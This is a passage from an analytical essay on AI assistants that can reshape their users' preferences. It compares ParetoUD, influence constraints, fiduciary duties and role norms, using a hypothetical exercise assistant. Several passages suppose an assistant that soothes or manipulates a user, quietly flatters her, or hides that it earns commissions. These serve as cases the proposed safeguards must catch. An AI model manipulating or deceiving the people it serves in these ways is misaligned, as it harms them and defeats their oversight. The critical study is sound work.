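| Taylor's preference state | Left stuck | Encouraged to cook | Encouraged to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cook | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Teacher | 0 | 2 | 10 |

All three policies are unambiguously desirable, but every self prefers both careers to being stuck, so ParetoUD rules out inaction. It doesn't determine which career the assistant should choose. Carroll and colleagues allow an arbitrary choice, though they suggest that voting theory might offer a fairer way to divide the gains between selves. If the assistant tosses a coin, the result also determines which of Taylor's possible selves will exist afterwards and approve of the choice.

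Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but it does not always satisfy ParetoUD, because it fails the efficiency requirement in Taylor's case. Kanwal and Tran therefore overstate their criticism when they say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Their practical worry is still reasonable, since ParetoUD recommends inaction for both Bob and Diana.

It also recommends inaction for Alice. The tempted and soothed selves reject C, and the long-run and tempted selves reject S. Choosing between C and S at random doesn't help, because the tempted self dislikes both.

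Someone who thinks present bias is a mistake might take away the tempted Alice's veto. C still fails, because the soothed Alice rates it at −6, even though she will never exist if the assistant simply holds Alice to her plan. S also fails, because the long-run Alice rates it at −1.

Without the tempted self, one odd policy does pass. If the assistant chooses C with probability 1/3 and S with probability 2/3, the long-run Alice expects (2 − 2)/3 = 0 and the soothed Alice expects (−6 + 6)/3 = 0, so the lottery is tied with doing nothing. On any particular evening, though, one of them gets something she considers worse than having no assistant. Unambiguous desirability therefore protects each self's expected total, but not her outcome every time.

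Checking the condition is also hard in practice, because developers would need to know every preference state a person could reach and how she would score everything while in that state. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn this from many different people, but it works only if the sample includes people in every relevant state. The sample would be incomplete if the assistant could put someone into a state nobody had been in before. The developers would then miss a state in which the person might have objected, and their guarantee would look stronger than it was.

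### Why a more capable assistant may offer less

Suppose developers have set aside the tempted Alice's veto and are comparing two assistants. One can only do nothing or hold her to her plan, while the other can also soothe her.

The first assistant cannot produce a soothed Alice. The long-run Alice prefers C to N, so C is the only ParetoUD policy, and the developers can promise her a gain of 2. The second assistant can produce a soothed Alice, who vetoes C. The best it can offer is N, or a lottery that is no better, so the guaranteed gain falls to zero. The ability to soothe weakens the guarantee even if the second assistant never uses it.

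Carroll and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but a general version follows from their definitions:

1. Give an assistant some new actions. It can still do everything it could do before, with the same effects.
2. Its old policies can still lead to every preference state they led to before. The set Θ therefore keeps all its members and may gain some.
3. An old policy now has to satisfy all the old states and any new ones.
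4. The new states can reject an old policy that used to pass, but they can't rescue one that used to fail.

So the set of old policies that are unambiguously desirable can shrink but not grow. Carroll and colleagues make the related observation that adding an unreachable ideal preference state to Θ makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy. It also weakens the efficiency requirement, because it is harder for one policy to be better than another under every preference state.

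A preference state counts as reachable, and so has a veto, if it has any chance of occurring under at least one policy. If the assistant had a one-in-a-million chance of talking Alice out of caring about her health, the Alice who no longer cared would have the same veto as if the assistant always succeeded.

New abilities can also improve a guarantee, because some of the new policies may pass. Suppose an assistant that can't soothe Alice learns to find her an equally healthy class that takes half the effort. Going is then worth −3 + 8 = +5 to her long-run self and −3 + 4 = +1 to her tempted self, so both agree and nobody has to set aside a veto. The ability to change what she wants, however, can create new objectors, so developers may be able to promise more if they remove it. Training the assistant not to soothe her wouldn't be enough, because Θ includes every state its available actions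 could produce, even if it would never choose those actions.

One way to avoid this result is to give a veto only to selves who could arise under the proposed policy or under inaction. The soothed Alice then can't block C, because she doesn't arise if the assistant does nothing or holds Alice to her plan. The long-run Alice can still block S, because she exists before the soothing begins. New abilities no longer create new vetoes over old policies, because they don't affect which selves those policies produce. This rule is also closer to Pettigrew's test, which considers only the people who exist before and after a nudge.

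But the narrower rule gives up some protection. A chatbot might quietly flatter a user who is happy with it before and after, but who would be appalled if someone explained what it was doing. If she would never find out under either the chatbot's policy or inaction, the objection she would make if she knew doesn't count under the narrower rule. Under the original rule, it would count as long as the chatbot was able to tell her the truth. The narrower rule doesn't resolve time inconsistency either. Alice is still tempted every Thursday, so C still fails unless someone decides that her objection while tempted doesn't count.

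### Taking away a veto

A more direct reply is that selves produced by illegitimate influence should have no veto. It seems perverse for an assistant to abandon Alice's plan because of objections from someone it could create only by manipulating her. With N, C and S as the only policies, the results are:

| Selves with a veto | Options that pass |
|---|---|
| Long-run, tempted and soothed | N |
| Long-run and soothed | N |
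| Long-run and tempted | N |
| Long-run only | N and C |

C passes only if both the tempted and the soothed Alice lose their vetoes. Excluding the tempted Alice requires a welfare standard on which her extra concern for the present doesn't count. Excluding the soothed Alice requires a judgement that soothing is an illegitimate way to change someone. Present bias could be a mistake without the soothing being manipulation, or the reverse.

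We can't make the second judgement from the scores. Suppose Alice is healthy but constantly anxious about illness, and trains so much that she is damaging her joints. Soothing her would do her good. Her long-run self still rates another session at +2, because she believes it will protect her from diseases she is unlikely to get, and she still dislikes the idea of worrying less. The scores are the same as before, but the soothed Alice is now probably the better judge. Removing the soothed Alice's veto would let the assistant hold Alice to a plan that is hurting her.

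Developers would need to know whether her worries were accurate, what she had agreed to, and how the assistant changed her mind to tell the two stories apart. Tests of legitimacy are based on facts like these. The test must also not depend on whether the person objects after the change. Otherwise, a company could dismiss any dissatisfied customer as the product of bad influence, and every policy it liked would eventually pass.

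If developers wrongly keep a veto, Alice may miss out on help, but if they wrongly remove one, the assistant may do something to her that one of her reasonable selves would have rejected, while the developers still claim that everyone who counts has agreed. The reply is still sound when there is good evidence of manipulation, because requiring unanimity among all possible selves would otherwise let a manipulator's hypothetical victims control what happens to real people. But developers who rely on it still have to judge which influence is acceptable.

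Carroll and colleagues reach a similar view of the wider problem. Designers can add value cautiously and risk favouring inaction, or they can make contested judgements and risk harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that if inaction is the only unambiguously desirable option, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Promises about influence

Developers could instead promise to leave Alice's preferences alone. Constrained real-time reward includes this promise. Her expected real-time reward is also at least as high as it would be under inaction, because inaction satisfies the constraint. Both promises assume that developers can predict how her preferences would develop with and without the assistant.

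This rules out S. If holding Alice to her plan has no effect on her preference states, the assistant chooses C, which is worth +2 in real-time reward. Many people would probably want this result, and it doesn't require listing every self she might become. But the constraint doesn't protect the tempted Alice, because it limits only what the assistant can do to her preferences, and dragging her to the gym against her will might leave them unchanged. If it left her resentful, C would break the constraint, because moods are part of a preference state.

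Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence are looser and could allow some resentment. They don't guarantee that the person benefits. If the assistant's estimate of her well-being is wrong, she could end up worse off even if her preferences stay well within the permitted range.

Their constraints could also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the conflict between Alice's values and her appetites would add up to 50 over a year without the assistant, and the designers have set the limit on conflict at 30. If reducing it to 30 would require changing her preferences more than the influence limit allows, no policy is acceptable, including the baseline of inaction. Under unambiguous desirability, by contrast, inaction is always acceptable.

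Kanwal and Tran's model separates the assistant's actions from the product's interface, which presents information, frames choices and asks for input. Designers control much of that interface. Any guarantee about how an assistant affects people therefore assumes a particular interface. If the company later makes "skip today's session" the default button, the same assistant may influence Alice differently, and the developers would have to check the guarantee again.

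Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' theorem on repeated assistance games can't fill the gap, because it doesn't cover an assistant capable of soothing Alice.

### Fiduciary duties

Doctors and lawyers also advise people who change their minds and can be swayed by the advice. Their patients and clients have no proof that they will end up better off, and rely mainly on rules about how professionals must behave.

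*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) applies some of these rules to AI. A fiduciary is a trusted agent with a legal duty of loyalty and care towards the person who relies on it, called the principal. Loyalty means putting the principal's interests first, and care means following good practice. Benthall and Shekman propose that designers identify the setting in which a system operates, then its principals, then their best interests, and then work out what loyalty and care require there.

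Legal scholars justify these duties in two ways. One is that the principal is vulnerable because she has given power over her body, money or affairs to someone who knows more than she does. The other is that no contract can cover everything, and a court can fill the gaps later by asking what the parties would have agreed to if they could have negotiated every detail.

Both reasons fit Alice's assistant quite well. She told it to refuse requests for unhealthy food, but she probably never thought to forbid it from soothing her. She would have forbidden that too if she had thought of it, so a court could count the soothing as a breach even though her instructions didn't mention it. However, this reasoning relies on what Alice wanted when she signed up, so it favours her initial self much as initial reward does. If Alice had since changed her mind for good reasons, she would have to show that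 her interests had changed too.

More specific duties can reduce the need to guess. In trust law, the prudent investor rule holds trustees to an accepted standard for managing a portfolio, so they don't have to work out each beneficiary's tastes. An exercise assistant could similarly follow medical guidance on how much activity is healthy. Benthall and Shekman also list duties that other researchers have suggested for AI assistants, including avoiding conflicts of interest, being open about their objectives and asking users for enough input.

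The duty of impartiality, which applies when a trustee's beneficiaries want different things, seems particularly relevant. The trustee may favour one beneficiary over another, but not out of self-interest or favouritism. Benthall and Shekman discuss the duty for groups of people, but one could extend it to Alice's selves. Her assistant could then hold her to her plan or let her off, as long as it had a reason connected with her interests, but it couldn't soothe her to get her to renew her subscription.

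That allows C and N, and might even allow S if the assistant sincerely judged that Alice would be happier. A fiduciary duty mainly constrains reasons and methods, so it can't guarantee a good outcome, just as a patient can get worse under a loyal and careful doctor. The duty also needs someone to enforce it, and Benthall and Shekman describe its application to computer systems as unsettled law. They report that the European Union's Data Governance Act already requires certain companies that handle people's data on their behalf to act in those people's best interests, but handling data is a much narrower task than running someone's diary.

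### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and question whether a person's preferences should be the target at all. They argue that a system serving someone in a particular role should meet the standards appropriate to that role, so a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. They treat people's judgements of its answers as evidence about those standards, and argue that RLHF was never a way to recover a person's "true reward function".

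Roles can supply information that the scores leave out. Diana hired a personal trainer, and trainers are supposed to push people who don't feel like exercising, but a news service isn't supposed to turn its readers into conspiracy theorists. Role-based standards could therefore let an assistant nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, which no rule based only on their rewards and transitions could do. They could also permit an exercise coach to choose C while requiring a restaurant-booking service to choose N.

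The approach is less helpful when the role is vague. A general-purpose assistant might be both Alice's coach and her waiter, and it isn't obvious which standards apply when she cancels the gym to go out for a burger. Someone also has to set the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on them.

This also requires agreement, but it may be easier to reach than unanimity among Alice's selves, because the stakeholders are people who exist and they have to agree on general rules instead of on what should happen to her this evening. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, also consider AI systems whose decisions affect people, and other AI agents, with conflicting goals and values. Alice's selves can't negotiate in the same way, because they are never present at the same time. If she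 helps write the rules on a quiet Sunday, her tempted self will be represented only by what she remembers of being tempted.

A rule of conduct is still easier to check than the other guarantees. An auditor needs only the transcript and the accounts to find out whether an assistant told Alice something false about her health or hid that it earns a commission on takeaways. Developers would need to know what every possible Alice wants before they could tell whether the assistant had made each of them better off.
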